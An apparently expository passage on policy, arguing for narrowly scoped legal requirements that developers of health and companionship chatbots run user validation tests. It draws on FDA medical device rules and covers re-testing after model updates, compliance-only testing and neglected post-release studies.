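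The device rules reduce repeated testing by basing it on whether a change affects the interface, the users or a critical task, but a new model changes most of a chatbot's interface. A regulator could have developers start with automated checks of the behaviour that mattered in the last user study, such as whether the assistant asks about other medicines. Developers would then repeat the study only if that behaviour had changed, the product had new functions or users, or a set period had passed.

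A legal requirement to test could also encourage companies to run tests only to comply. A company could recruit 15 confident chatbot users, give them easy questions and file the result. The FDA guards against this by specifying who takes part and which tasks they attempt, and by offering to review the plan beforehand. This scrutiny requires expert staff, and a regulator responsible for every AI product would have far too few.

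Testing before release can draw attention away from what happens later. Craig Deckard says that experts on the pharmaceutical industry described a strong emphasis on testing before sale, while required follow-up studies did not always happen. Skipping later studies would be a serious mistake for AI, because dependence develops slowly and rare errors appear only among millions of users. Deckard adds that early choices about testing rules have been hard to reverse in some fields, which is a reason to begin with a narrow legal duty.

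The case for legally required validation tests is much stronger for products that people foreseeably use for health decisions or companionship, however they are marketed, than for AI systems in general. A tool that removes the background from holiday photographs is unlikely to injure anyone, so testing it would waste money and the regulator's time. For the higher-risk products, a law could require developers to identify the critical tasks, test them with each main group of users, and publish the method and the results, including the failures. Running 45 sessions would probably not be an excessive burden for a company with 500 million users, and a small firm could start with a limited release while it collected the evidence.
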